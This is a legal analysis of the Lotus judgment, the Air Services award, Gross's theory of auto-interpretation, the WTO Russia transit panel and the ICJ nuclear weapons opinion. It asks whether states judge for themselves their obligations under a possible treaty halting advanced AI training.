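# The Lotus principle, the Air Services arbitration and states as judges of their own AI halt obligations

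## Who decides what international law requires of a state

The Lotus principle holds that a state is free to act unless a rule of international law forbids it. The name comes from a 1927 judgment in which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the world court between the two world wars, refused to presume limits on what states may do. In the Air Services award of 1978, arbitrators ruling between the United States and France wrote that each state establishes its own legal situation towards others. The two decisions are usually cited together as authority for the view that a state judges its own obligations.

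That view matters for proposals to stop the training of the most advanced AI systems by international agreement. Such an agreement would impose a halt obligation, a duty to stop or not to begin specified training. The duty might take effect at a capability trigger, a stated level of AI ability. One government may believe that a system has reached that level while another denies it. If they haven't agreed on who will settle the dispute, each will start from its own reading of the text, and much will depend on how much legal weight that reading carries.

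### Treaty, custom and the consent of states

International law has no parliament, and its rules come mainly from treaties and custom. Treaties are written agreements that bind the states that join them. A customary rule arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and it can bind a state that never signed anything. *A Quiet Revolution in the Making?* (Zarbiyev, 2023) describes the traditional picture, in which states make both kinds of rules. A state becomes party to a treaty only by agreeing to it, and one long-standing theory explains custom as tacit consent.

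International courts also depend on consent. The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, cannot summon a government the way a national court summons a defendant. Tomuschat (2019), in a commentary on the article of the Court's Statute that governs its jurisdiction, describes how states can consent. Two states can sign a special agreement (a compromis) that puts a defined question to the Court. They may already belong to a treaty with a clause sending disputes there. Or each may have made a standing declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance. Arbitration also requires agreement, since the parties set up the tribunal themselves for the dispute. Once the parties have consented, the decision binds them, which Pellet (2011), in *Judicial Settlement of International Disputes*, counts among the features that courts and arbitral tribunals share.

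When none of these routes is available, no judge can decide the dispute, and most disputes between states never go before a judge. A government sure of its case cannot force the other side into court, and the other side has little reason to agree to go if its own case is weak. The two sides negotiate, protest or let the matter drop.

### Four claims

People who say that states are "judges in their own cause" may mean any of four things.

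1. A state is free where no rule exists. For example, a state that has joined no treaty on missile tests, and that no customary rule restrains, breaks no law by testing a missile.
2. A state reads its own obligations first. A government that has promised to limit its heavy bombers has to decide whether its new aircraft is one.
3. A state may act against another on that reading. A government concludes that its neighbour has broken a fisheries treaty and closes its ports to the neighbour's boats, although another treaty opens them.
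4. A state's reading is final. The same government announces that its finding of a breach settles the matter, for the neighbour and for any court.

None of these four claims follows from the one before it. A state can be entitled to interpret its treaty first and still owe compensation if a tribunal later finds that interpretation wrong. It can be entitled to form its own view of another state's conduct without being entitled to retaliate. The rest of this report is about which of the four claims the decided cases support.

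### Leo Gross on auto-interpretation

The standard account of the state as the first interpreter of international law is a 1953 essay by the international lawyer Leo Gross, *States as Organs of International Law and the Problem of Autointerpretation*. Gross started from the fact that international law has no general authority with the power to declare for every state what the rules mean. Each state therefore has to interpret them for itself, which is called auto-interpretation.

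In his essay, quoted at length in *Judicial Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, a paper from the Jean Monnet Center at New York University, Gross wrote that a state's interpretation of international law is not a "decision" and is "neither final nor binding upon the other parties". He held that each state has a right to interpret the law for itself but no right "to decide questions of international law", and by deciding he meant making decisions that bind others.

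Gross's reason was the equality of states. Only the two parties to a bilateral treaty acting together, or a tribunal they have empowered, have the authority to fix its meaning. If one could fix it alone, it would be creating a rule for the other and so placing the other under its jurisdiction. Gross applied the same reasoning to treaties with many parties. Each party has its own reading, but only all of them jointly, or a procedure they have accepted, can produce an authoritative one. When a state illegitimately treats its own reading as authoritative, Gross called it "autodecision". He thought this was easy to confuse with a state merely holding its own reading, "for want of a compulsory procedure", because a view that nobody is in a position to overrule looks very much like a ruling. He acknowledged that two states may hold opposite readings for years, or forever, and that nobody may ever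 learn which of them was right.

*Judicial Kompetenz-Kompetenz* reads Gross as describing a stand-off that is inevitable in practice but has "little, if any, normative value". This reading goes somewhat further than Gross's quoted words, since Gross did call auto-interpretation a right. The paper is more convincing about what happens once states create a court. It answers the scholar Schilling, who had argued that members of the European Community could follow their own reading of its treaties even after the European Court of Justice had ruled against them. The paper objects that binding settlement would then bind nobody. A government can still defy the tribunal, and some have, but it then commits a violation and bears responsibility for it. States that dislike the risk can choose something else when they draft the treaty, such as a committee that can only make recommendations.

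Seventy years after Gross, more bodies interpret international law, but Zarbiyev points out that no formal legal instrument allocates interpretive authority among states, courts and expert bodies. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main code on the subject, sets out how to interpret treaties but not whose interpretation prevails. Attempts to fill this gap have met resistance. In 2008 the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that oversees the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, drafted a statement that its views in individual cases were legally binding. Several states objected, with the United States calling this an "extraordinary assertion of authority", and the Committee removed the claim.

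Gross ranked the joint reading of all the parties highest, but it too has lost some of its standing. In 2018 the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, concluded that agreements among the parties on what their treaty means "are not necessarily legally binding". In Zarbiyev's account, an interpretation has more authority the more obvious or persuasive it looks to others, given what the surrounding legal community already believes. A reading put forward by one interested government therefore starts at a large disadvantage, though it may still prevail.

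### Retorsion and countermeasures

Trouble usually begins when a state acts on its legal opinion, and lawyers divide such acts into two kinds. Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, such as ending aid or refusing new trade licences, and a government needs no legal finding against anyone to do it. A countermeasure is an act that would ordinarily be unlawful but is allowed because it responds to another state's earlier breach and aims to bring that state back into compliance. The Air Services arbitrators accepted countermeasures, subject to conditions.

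The same conduct can be retorsion or a countermeasure. If a government refuses to sell advanced chips to a rival and no agreement entitles the rival to buy them, the refusal is retorsion. If a trade treaty does, the refusal needs a justification, and the government can call it a countermeasure only by pointing to a breach by the rival. That justification depends on the government's own reading of the law and fails if the reading is wrong.

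### Self-judging clauses and the WTO

Besides taking countermeasures, a state can avoid a trade obligation by relying on an exception written into the treaty. In a self-judging clause, the exception is worded so that the test is whether the state itself believes a condition holds. If a state's reading is final anywhere, it should be final here, because the other parties have agreed to the wording.

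The best-known example is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), part of the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to fissionable materials, relate to traffic in arms and military supplies, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

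*Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first WTO panel report to interpret this article. Ukraine complained in 2016 about Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. From January 2016, the traffic had to detour through Belarus, with identification seals and registration cards. From July, Russia also banned the transit of some classes of goods unless it authorised an exception. Bans dating from November 2014 covered certain animal and plant products coming through Belarus. Russia invoked the security exception instead of trying to show that these measures complied with the ordinary trade rules. It argued that nobody could re-evaluate its judgment, and asked the panel to note the invocation and go no further.

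The United States, a third party in the case, also opposed review. In a letter of November 2017 it said that the panel "lacks the authority to review the invocation of Article XXI". It later argued that the panel had jurisdiction, in the sense that WTO members had set it up and referred Ukraine's complaint to it, but that the dispute was "non-justiciable" because no legal criteria exist for judging what a state considers its essential security interests to be. Australia, Brazil and Turkey argued that states have wide discretion, subject to some review.

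The WTO panel first considered whether the words "which it considers" govern only "necessary", or also "essential security interests", or even the three listed circumstances. It rejected the widest reading because the list is meant to limit a member's discretion, and the limit would be useless if the member could declare it satisfied at will. An outsider can establish as a matter of fact whether there is a war or an emergency and whether the member acted while it lasted. The panel added that the Russian reading would make a member's trade obligations depend on a "mere expression of the unilateral will of that Member".

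The drafting history supported the same conclusion. The negotiators of 1947 wanted to give states "some latitude" about their security interests while curbing abuse through the list of circumstances. When the Australian delegate asked whether the ordinary complaint procedure would still apply, the American delegate gave an assurance that it would. The panel therefore also rejected the argument that the dispute was non-justiciable, so far as that argument relied on the clause being totally self-judging.

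The panel defined an emergency as a situation of armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state. Political or economic disputes qualify only if they give rise to defence and military interests or law and public order interests. Relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 clearly met this definition. The UN General Assembly had recognised by December 2016 that the situation involved armed conflict, and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. The panel saw no need to say who was responsible for it.

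The panel left the rest largely to Russia. Each member defines its own essential security interests, since these depend on its situation and perceptions. Each member also decides whether a measure is necessary to protect those interests. The panel thought the words "which it considers" would otherwise have no legal effect.

The remaining check was good faith, which the panel applied to both a member's claimed interests and its measures. A member may not relabel ordinary trade interests as security interests, and must describe its security interests well enough to show that they are genuine. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more specific that description must be. The measures must also be minimally plausible as protection for those interests. They fail only if they are so remote from, or unrelated to, the emergency that nobody could believe the member adopted them for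 that purpose.

Russia met both requirements while explaining very little. It described the emergency as a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, refugees and lost control of a border. When the panel asked how closely this matched reality, Russia's representative cited a paragraph in one of Ukraine's own trade reports that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel called Russia's account of its interests allusive but "minimally satisfactory" in the circumstances. The case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* reports that the panel found no inconsistency on Russia's part and that the WTO adopted the panel's report on 26 April 2019.

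It is unclear how much this test constrains states. Ukraine had argued that the 2016 restrictions were retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union. The panel accepted that they were a direct response to the agreement's entry into force, but considered this only a partial explanation, because Ukraine's turn towards the Union was connected to the events that led to the emergency. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an economic analysis of the case, finds obvious economic motives for the restrictions and argues that these motives put both plausibility and good faith in question. The criticism has force, because a state with mixed motives and a real conflict on its border will pass this test nearly every time. Under the panel's reasoning, it would be harder for a state to invoke security in a commercial rivalry with no fighting nearby, though the panel did not have to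 decide such a case.

Two features of the dispute limit what it shows about other treaties. First, Article XXI contains the words "which it considers". The International Court of Justice, in its 1986 judgment between Nicaragua and the United States, contrasted it with the security exception in the treaty before the court, which lacked those words. A party to a treaty without such words has a weaker claim to deference. Second, Russia could not veto the panel in 2017. Until 1989 the GATT set up panels only by positive consensus, so a government facing a complaint could block the proceedings, and in practice its judgment about its own security went unreviewed. Under a treaty with the same clause but no compulsory procedure, Russia could have kept its restrictions without any competent body reviewing them, and Ukraine would have been equally free to go on calling them illegal.

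## The Lotus judgment of 1927

Unlike Russia and Ukraine, which argued over a treaty article on security, France and Turkey disagreed in the Lotus case about whether any rule covered what had happened. The judges had to decide which state that uncertainty favoured.

### The collision and the prosecution

France and Turkey both accepted the facts that the Permanent Court of International Justice set out in *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927). Just before midnight on 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus*, bound for Constantinople (now Istanbul), collided with the Turkish coal ship *Boz-Kourt*. The collision happened on the high seas, five or six nautical miles north of Cape Sigri on Lesbos. The *Boz-Kourt* broke in two and sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. The crew of the *Lotus* rescued ten people and reached Constantinople the next day.

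The officer of the watch on the *Lotus* had been a French lieutenant named Demons. On 5 August the Turkish authorities asked him to come ashore to give evidence, questioned him and arrested him. They also arrested Hassan Bey, the captain of the *Boz-Kourt*, who had survived. The victims' families had complained, and the public prosecutor charged both men with manslaughter. Demons objected that a Turkish court had no jurisdiction over him. The criminal court overruled him on 28 August, and on 15 September it sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds. Hassan Bey received a slightly heavier sentence.

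France protested at once. The dispute was sensitive in Turkey because, for centuries, arrangements known as the Capitulations had sent many cases against foreigners to foreign consuls instead of the ordinary Ottoman courts. Turkey ended these arrangements in the peace treaty it signed at Lausanne in July 1923. The French judge Weiss, in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Weiss*, called the Capitulations "hampering servitudes" that had put Turkey in an inferior position among nations, though he voted against Turkey. Article 15 of a convention signed the same day as the peace treaty provided that questions of jurisdiction between Turkey and the other parties would follow "the principles of international law", which nobody had written down.

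### The question in the special agreement

On 2 September 1926, while Demons was still in custody, Turkey announced that it had no objection to taking the dispute to The Hague. France agreed four days later, and on 12 October the two governments signed a special agreement in Geneva. They asked the Court whether Turkey, by prosecuting Demons, had "acted in conflict with the principles of international law – and if so, what principles". If it had, the Court was to decide how much compensation Turkey owed, and France wanted 6,000 Turkish pounds.

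The two sides disagreed about who had to produce a rule. France argued that the Turkish courts needed a title to jurisdiction that international law recognised. Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless international law prohibited it. If the judges found no rule either way, the outcome would depend on which theory they accepted.

The wording of the special agreement helped Turkey. The Permanent Court of International Justice pointed out that the two governments had asked which principles Turkey's prosecution of Demons might have violated, not which principles would permit it, a question that would have favoured France. But the Court said that "the very nature and existing conditions of international law" also required it to put the question this way, so its answer cannot be dismissed as the result of careless drafting in Geneva.

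France also cited the drafting history of Article 15 as evidence that Turkey needed permission to exercise jurisdiction. At Lausanne, Turkey had proposed an amendment giving its courts jurisdiction over some crimes committed in third countries. The British delegate rejected it, and the French and Italian delegates expressed reservations. The Court replied that it did not need to consult drafting history where a text was clear enough. It added that the drafters had also dropped an earlier version limiting Turkish jurisdiction to crimes committed in Turkey, which was equally strong evidence against France's reading.

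### The two defaults

The Permanent Court of International Justice began its reasoning on the general question with the source of legal obligation. It said that international law governs relations between independent states, and that the rules binding them "emanate from their own free will". States express that will in treaties, or in usages that they generally accept as law. From this the Court drew its most famous sentence: "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed." If states are bound only by rules they have made or accepted, someone has to show that they made or accepted a restriction before a court can find that it exists.

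In the next sentence, which is much less famous, the Court said that the "first and foremost restriction" on a state is that it may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state, unless custom or a treaty permits it. For example, Turkish police could not have gone to Marseille to arrest Demons. Action on foreign territory is therefore prohibited by default, and a state that wants to act there must find a rule that permits it.

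Within its own territory, a state may by default apply its laws and use its courts even for acts that took place abroad. The Court said states have "a wide measure of discretion", which prohibitive rules limit only in certain cases. Its reasons were partly practical. States had adopted very different laws on offences committed abroad, and other states had not objected. The French theory, which required a rule granting jurisdiction, would also have applied to civil cases. It would often have paralysed the courts there, because judges could seldom cite such a rule that was universally accepted.

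Demons's case fell under the second of these starting points because Turkey had arrested and tried him on its own territory. But the judges still had to consider whether criminal law followed a different rule. Criminal law is mainly territorial in every country, and France argued that this was a principle of international law, with exceptions only where a rule expressly allowed them.

The Court thought it could avoid choosing between the two theories. It reasoned that even if France was right that states may not, in general, extend their criminal law beyond their borders, that principle would itself be a restriction on states, so someone would have to prove that it existed as custom and covered collisions at sea. On either theory, the judges would be looking for a rule that prohibited the prosecution. This argument is not entirely neutral, because it assumes that the territorial principle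 must be proved as custom, which the dissenters denied.

### France's three prohibitions

France proposed three rules that would have barred the prosecution. One was that a state may not prosecute a foreigner for an act abroad merely because the victim was its national. The Permanent Court of International Justice did not decide whether this was correct, because Turkey had a stronger basis for jurisdiction. The effects of the alleged negligence had occurred on the *Boz-Kourt*, and for jurisdiction, a ship on the high seas counts as the territory of the state whose flag it flies. Courts in many countries, including France, treated an offence as committed at home if its effects occurred there.

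France next relied on the rule that a ship on the high seas is subject only to the authority of its flag state. The Court accepted the rule and agreed that Turkey would have broken the law if a nearby Turkish warship had sent an officer aboard the *Lotus* to take evidence. But the rule prohibited acting on the foreign ship, and did not prevent Turkey from later prosecuting someone on Turkish soil for what he had done on that ship. The flag made the *Lotus* equivalent to French territory, with no greater protection. An act on one country's ship with effects on another's was therefore like an act in one country with effects in another.

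The last candidate was a custom specific to collisions. France observed that courts outside the flag state rarely heard criminal prosecutions after collisions, and inferred that states had tacitly agreed to leave these cases to the flag state. The Court replied that this would only show that states had often abstained from prosecuting. A custom would exist only if they had abstained because they were "conscious of having a duty to abstain". Lawyers still cite this passage because it makes silence and inaction poor evidence of a prohibition. A state may abstain for other reasons, such as lacking the money to build a particular weapon.

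The decided cases did not support France either. After a collision between the *Ortigia* and the *Oncle-Joseph*, a French court had favoured the flag state and Italian courts had not. Belgian courts had prosecuted after the *Ekbatana* struck the *West-Hinder*. The Court noted that France had not protested against the Italian proceedings, nor Germany against the Belgian ones. It thought both would surely have protested if they had believed the prosecutions unlawful.

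The Court refused to infer a legal belief from states' failure to prosecute but inferred one from their failure to protest, and there is some tension between the two. The Spanish judge Altamira, in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Altamira*, objected that governments often keep quiet about injuries to their citizens abroad "from indolence or from anxiety to avoid diplomatic complications". His list of ten precedents contained only two protests by governments, but it also included protests by courts and local authorities, and decisions that had deferred to the flag state. He thought that most of the precedents the parties had cited supported France. The majority's inference from the missing protests is plausible for two governments that plainly knew about the trials, but two governments are a small sample.

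The Court found no prohibition, so it concluded that both countries had jurisdiction. The negligence had begun on one ship and taken effect on the other, and without both elements there was no offence. In the Court's view, justice would not have been satisfied, nor the interests of both states protected, by giving the case to one state alone or by letting each judge only what had happened on its own ship.

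### Six votes against six

The twelve judges divided equally, and President Max Huber used his casting vote in favour of Turkey. One of the six dissenters, the American judge Moore, agreed with the majority that international law did not reserve prosecutions in collision cases for the flag state. He counted seven judges against five on that question, which was the main one in the case. *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore* explains that he differed only over Article 6 of the Turkish Penal Code, which allowed Turkey to punish foreigners for offences committed abroad against Turkey or its nationals. The majority had declined to rule on that article because the special agreement concerned the fact of the prosecution, not the Turkish provision behind it.

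But the seven judges did not all share the same reasoning. Moore said he reached his conclusion "by a somewhat independent course". He began from every state's authority over foreigners as well as citizens within its territory, and held that an accused foreigner must show either a special immunity or a conflict between local and international law. The passage about restrictions that cannot be presumed therefore reflects the reasoning of six judges, one of whom also gave the casting vote.

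The Dutch judge Loder attacked that passage in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*. Turkey's defence, he wrote, was that "under international law everything which is not prohibited is permitted", and he complained that the Court had accepted it. He thought this went against the spirit of a mostly unwritten body of law that depends on general agreement among states. In his view, the territorial limit on criminal law followed directly from the independence of states, so France did not have to prove it as a custom. If each state is sovereign at home, he reasoned, a state's criminal law cannot reach a foreigner in another state's territory. States had agreed on exceptions, chiefly for offences against a state's own security or credit, but these did not cover a negligent collision.

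Loder also rejected the idea that the offence had taken place on the *Boz-Kourt*. He argued that an offence happens where the offender is, and that locating it elsewhere is a legal fiction. He accepted this fiction for a shot fired across a frontier or a parcel bomb, where the offender means to do harm in another place. Demons had never been on the Turkish ship and had meant no harm to anyone.

Weiss made a similar argument from the consensus of nations, which he considered the only source of international law. He accepted sovereignty as the first rule of the system but thought that Turkey had extended it beyond its natural limit, the frontier. In his view, the law of the flag applied on the high seas, where no state has territory. He also questioned whether the victims had died on Turkish "territory", since the force of the collision might have thrown them into the sea.

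Altamira's dissent is the most interesting on the question of states as judges in their own cause. He assumed for argument's sake that no rule forbade Turkey's conduct, but thought a state's freedom to apply its laws to foreigners still depended on the express or tacit consent of the other states concerned. In his view, the freedom ceased once the state most directly affected protested, subject to the outcome of an investigation into the dispute. This would have given France's objection immediate legal effect. It would also have let any government suspend another's freedom by objecting, and the majority did not adopt it. Altamira also warned, correctly, that readers would stretch the decision beyond its intention, whatever reservations the Court attached.

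### The later treaties on collisions

States eventually replaced the rule under which Turkey had won. A 1952 Brussels convention reserved criminal proceedings after a collision at sea for the flag state, while allowing a state to try its own nationals for offences on foreign ships. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas took the same approach. So does Article 97 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which allows only the flag state or the accused's state of nationality to bring criminal or disciplinary proceedings against the master or crew. The Brazilian jurist Godoy concludes that Article 97 would have led to a different decision in the Lotus case. Only France could have tried Demons, a Frenchman serving on a French ship, though Turkey could still have tried Hassan Bey.

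These treaties show that governments came to prefer the outcome that Loder and Weiss had wanted, and a sailor who enters many ports has good reason to prefer it too. This doesn't prove that the judgment was wrong, though people sometimes treat it as proof. States can agree to restrict a freedom they dislike, and the Permanent Court of International Justice had itself mentioned efforts in Europe and America to prepare conventions that would limit states' discretion over jurisdiction. The treaties changed the law on collisions but did not address the argument about what happens when no rule exists.

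### Is everything allowed that is not forbidden?

The majority never used the popular wording of the Lotus principle, that international law allows whatever it does not forbid. The closest wording is in Loder's dissent, where he describes the Turkish argument in order to reject it. His summary may still be accurate, since he had sat through the deliberations.

He probably understood his colleagues correctly. The famous sentence concerns "the independence of States" in general, not just criminal jurisdiction. The Court derived it from the nature of international law, which suggests a general rule rather than one about shipping accidents. The judges also followed it when they looked for a prohibition, found none, and declared Turkey's conduct lawful without naming any rule that permitted it. They concluded that Turkey had acted "in virtue of the discretion which international law leaves to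 every sovereign State". On the traditional reading, this is what it means for a legal order to have no legislature above the states, and a judge who invented restrictions would be legislating for them.

The slogan omits the default against exercising power on foreign territory, where a state may not act unless a rule permits it. It also leads people to look for an explicit ban, although the Court looked for customs as well as treaties and said that it had examined every precedent and writing within reach. A state can therefore be under a prohibition that no treaty contains. The judges also stressed that they were deciding only the situation before them, which concerned courts and jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice has since had to consider whether the same presumption governs the use of weapons or a declaration of independence.

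An Hertogen, in *Letting Lotus Bloom* (2015), challenges the traditional reading more deeply by arguing that the coexistence of states itself limits their freedom. She starts from a passage that quotations usually omit, just before the sentence on restrictions, in which the Court wrote that states establish legal rules to regulate relations between "co-existing independent communities" or to achieve common aims. On this view, independence always belongs to several states at once. When one state's freedom conflicts with another's, it is not enough that no rule forbids the first state's conduct, since the same could be true of the second's.

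The judgment offers some support for this. The Court cited no treaty or practice for its prohibition on exercising power abroad, which it stated just after saying that restrictions cannot be presumed. If every restriction needed separate proof of consent, this one would have too. The easiest explanation is that independent states could not live side by side if each could send its police into the others, and that the Court regarded this limit as part of independence itself. The judges also defended shared jurisdiction over the collision partly as protecting the interests of both states, which sounds more like an accommodation between two sovereigns than a victory for one.

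In the sentence that mentions coexistence, the Court was describing the purposes for which states make rules. It did not call coexistence a rule in its own right or test the prosecution of Demons against it. If the Court had thought coexistence was a separate limit on states, this dispute between two friendly governments over a jailed officer would have been the obvious place to apply it. Hertogen's reading explains the ban on acting in foreign territory better than the traditional one does. But the traditional reading fits the Court's reasoning more closely for conduct at home that harms others abroad, even if it is arguably a poor rule for states whose actions increasingly affect each other.

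Her reading would also leave open who decides. Two governments can disagree about what coexistence requires at least as easily as about what a custom requires. Without a tribunal, a limit based on coexistence would give each government another legal argument but would not settle their dispute.

### Turkey's own view of the law

The judgment does not favour states deciding for themselves what the law requires, though supporters of either reading may assume that it does. Turkey acted on its own interpretation when it arrested and convicted Demons before any international body had ruled. France held the opposite interpretation with equal confidence. Neither could impose its view on the other, and in Leo Gross's terms both had interpreted the law without deciding it. They obtained a binding decision only because both agreed to ask for one.

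Once France and Turkey had submitted their dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, Turkey's opinion of its own jurisdiction carried no special weight. The Court referred to "its task of itself ascertaining what the international law is", and so looked beyond both parties' arguments. It did not ask whether Turkey had believed in good faith that it had jurisdiction, or whether a reasonable government could have believed so. It upheld the prosecution because of the effects on the *Boz-Kourt*, a Turkish ship, and left aside Turkey's claims that it could protect its nationals anywhere and that the two officers' cases belonged together.

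The Court wrote that where no prohibition applies, a state may choose whatever principles "it regards as best and most suitable". This phrase describes a choice of policy within the limits of the law, such as whether to prosecute foreign officers at all, so its slight resemblance to "it considers" in the WTO's security clause could mislead. The judges themselves decided where those limits lay. If one member of the majority had voted the other way, the Court would have found Turkey in breach from the start and moved on to France's claim for 6,000 pounds.

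The presumption is also of limited use once states have accepted a rule. Article 15 of the Lausanne convention was such a rule, and the Court interpreted it using the ordinary sense of the words, the rest of the article and the preamble, without first presuming the meaning that left Turkey freest. Similarly, a government that has signed a halt obligation for AI training can cite the Lotus judgment for training that the agreement doesn't cover. But if the dispute is over whether a system has reached the capability trigger, a rule exists and the parties disagree about its meaning or about the facts.

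## Silence of the law before the International Court: nuclear weapons, Kosovo and climate change

The Lotus judges presumed that states were free to act in a case about one ship's officer. Governments have since claimed the same freedom for their arsenals, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) came close to agreeing. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the American government had called Nicaragua's military build-up excessive and used it to justify its own actions against the country. The Court replied, in paragraph 269 of its judgment, that under international law only "such rules as may be accepted by the State concerned" can limit how heavily a sovereign state arms itself, and that this holds for all states.

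The statement follows the pattern of Lotus, since a state may arm as it chooses until someone identifies a limit it has accepted. The limit need not be in a treaty, because the Court wrote "by treaty or otherwise". But the statement covers only the weapons a state has, not when the state may use them, and this difference became important ten years later.

### The General Assembly's question on nuclear weapons

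In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the Court whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was "in any circumstance permitted under international law". The ICJ replied with *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion, which gives legal advice to the UN body that asks for it. Advisory opinions do not bind states, and the Court does not need the consent of the states whose conduct it discusses. The nuclear powers could ask the judges to decline the request, but no government could veto an answer. The United States argued that the question was vague and abstract, but only one of the fourteen judges voted against answering it.

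Some governments objected to the word "permitted" because it implied that a state needed authorisation from a treaty or custom. They argued that this contradicted a legal system built on sovereignty and consent. In their view, they were free to threaten or use nuclear weapons unless someone could show a prohibition that bound them. They cited the Lotus judgment for this presumption of freedom and the Nicaragua judgment for its application to weapons. Their opponents questioned whether Lotus was still good law and whether it suited such different circumstances. They also pointed out that the Nicaragua statement concerned only the possession of arms.

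The ICJ (1996) did not choose between these positions. It noted in paragraph 22 that the nuclear-weapon states appearing before it accepted, or at least did not dispute, that international law restricted their freedom. They had in mind especially humanitarian law, the rules on how armed forces may fight. Since both sides agreed that restrictions existed, the judges thought the burden of proof made little difference. This was reasonable, but it depended on the nuclear-weapon states' concession. The question would have been harder to avoid if a government had denied that any existing rule covered its new weapon.

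Later in the opinion, the Court made a finding that helped the nuclear powers. It found no rule specifically authorising the use of nuclear weapons, but also no rule making the legality of any weapon depend on authorisation (paragraph 52). It observed that states outlaw weapons by prohibiting them. The Court based this on state practice, whereas the judges of 1927 had reasoned from sovereignty. Its finding is therefore narrower than the Lotus principle. It describes how states have regulated weapons, and applying it to another activity would require evidence of the same practice there.

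### Looking for a prohibition

The judges began with treaties. Agreements of 1899, 1907 and 1925 ban poison and asphyxiating gases, and some states argued that these bans also covered nuclear weapons. The Court disagreed, because the parties had always understood the bans to cover only weapons whose main effect is to poison or asphyxiate. It inferred from the conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) that states ban weapons of mass destruction one type at a time. The nuclear powers had promised under regional treaties not to use nuclear weapons in Latin America and the South Pacific, but they had reserved the right to do so in certain circumstances, and no party had objected. The Court thought that the nuclear treaties might foreshadow a general ban but did not amount to one.

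The judges found no ban in custom either. No state had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which opponents took as evidence of a legal duty not to. The nuclear powers answered that the circumstances that might justify using them had fortunately never arisen. Custom requires states to believe they are legally bound, and the Court could not find that belief when states were so divided. The Lotus judges had similarly declined to infer a legal duty from a lack of prosecutions. The General Assembly had adopted resolutions declaring nuclear weapons illegal since 1961, but several had drawn many negative votes and abstentions. By eleven votes to three, the Court concluded that neither treaty nor custom contained a "comprehensive and universal prohibition" of nuclear weapons as such.

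Under a simple version of the Lotus principle, the Court could have stopped there and found nuclear weapons lawful. Instead, it went on to consider general rules that do not mention any particular weapon. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation, and self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. Humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians, weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets, and weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering.

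Most of these principles are older than nuclear weapons, and the conferences that updated them in 1949 and the 1970s did not address those weapons. The Court still held that the principles apply to all weapons, including "those of the future". No state had argued that nuclear weapons were too new for the existing rules, and Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had accepted that the law of armed conflict covered them. Existing law could therefore apply to a technology that had no specific rule.

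Environmental law also applied, though with less force. The Court recognised that states have a general duty to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment beyond their borders. Environmental treaties required a state to consider environmental damage when judging what was necessary and proportionate, but the Court did not believe they were meant to take away its right of self-defence.

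### The vote on extreme self-defence

The judges divided over what the general rules meant for nuclear weapons. The Court wrote that using them seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law, but it did not feel able to say that every use would be unlawful. The United Kingdom had given the example of a low-yield weapon fired at warships on the high seas, which might kill comparatively few civilians. The Court complained that no supporter of limited use had explained precisely when it would be justified, or whether it would tend to escalate into all-out nuclear war. The judges also considered each state's right to survival and the long-standing policy of deterrence.

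The Court concluded that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. But it could not "conclude definitively" whether such threat or use would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with the survival of a state at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph of the opinion, and the Court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria, carried it with his casting vote.

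The seven opponents wanted different outcomes. Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma thought the Court should have found nuclear weapons unlawful without this exception, while the French judge Gilbert Guillaume wanted it to recognise openly that deterrence was lawful. For reasons like this, *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court* calls the narrowness of the majority misleading.

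The Court did not say who decides whether a state's survival is at stake. In practice the threatened government will have to decide first, and the Court referred to "States believing they can exercise a nuclear response in self-defence". It also noted that the Charter requires states to report measures of self-defence to the Security Council immediately and preserves the Council's authority to act. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996) still warned that someone who read the Court's non-answer together with Lotus could infer that nuclear weapons might sometimes be lawful and that states could decide when.

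The Court wrote that international law would suffer from continuing disagreement about the status of weapons as deadly as nuclear weapons. It also found unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and bring those negotiations to a conclusion. It based this on Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

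### Does legal silence leave a state free?

Guillaume openly drew the conclusion that Shahabuddeen feared. He argued in *Separate Opinion of Judge Guillaume* (1996) that the Court had in effect found no legal guidance for states in extreme self-defence, and that where the law is silent "States remain free to act as they intend". He relied on the statement in Lotus that legal rules come from the free will of states, and on the Nicaragua statement about armaments. He also pointed out that weapons treaties are always written as prohibitions. The only national judgment he knew of on the subject, from a Tokyo court in 1963, had called the use of a new weapon legal as long as international law did not prohibit it. More fundamentally, he believed that no legal system could deprive its subjects of the right to defend their existence.

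Bedjaoui, whose vote had decided the matter, rejected this reading of the paragraph. He wrote in *Declaration of President Bedjaoui* (1996) that Lotus was of "very limited application" to nuclear weapons. It dated from a time when international society had few institutions and its law mainly helped states to coexist. Since then, states had built many organisations and accepted obligations towards the international community as a whole. He said the judges in 1927 had given a green light because they found no reason for a red one, whereas the Court of 1996 could give neither. He added that states should not take the Court's uncertainty as permission "to act as they please".

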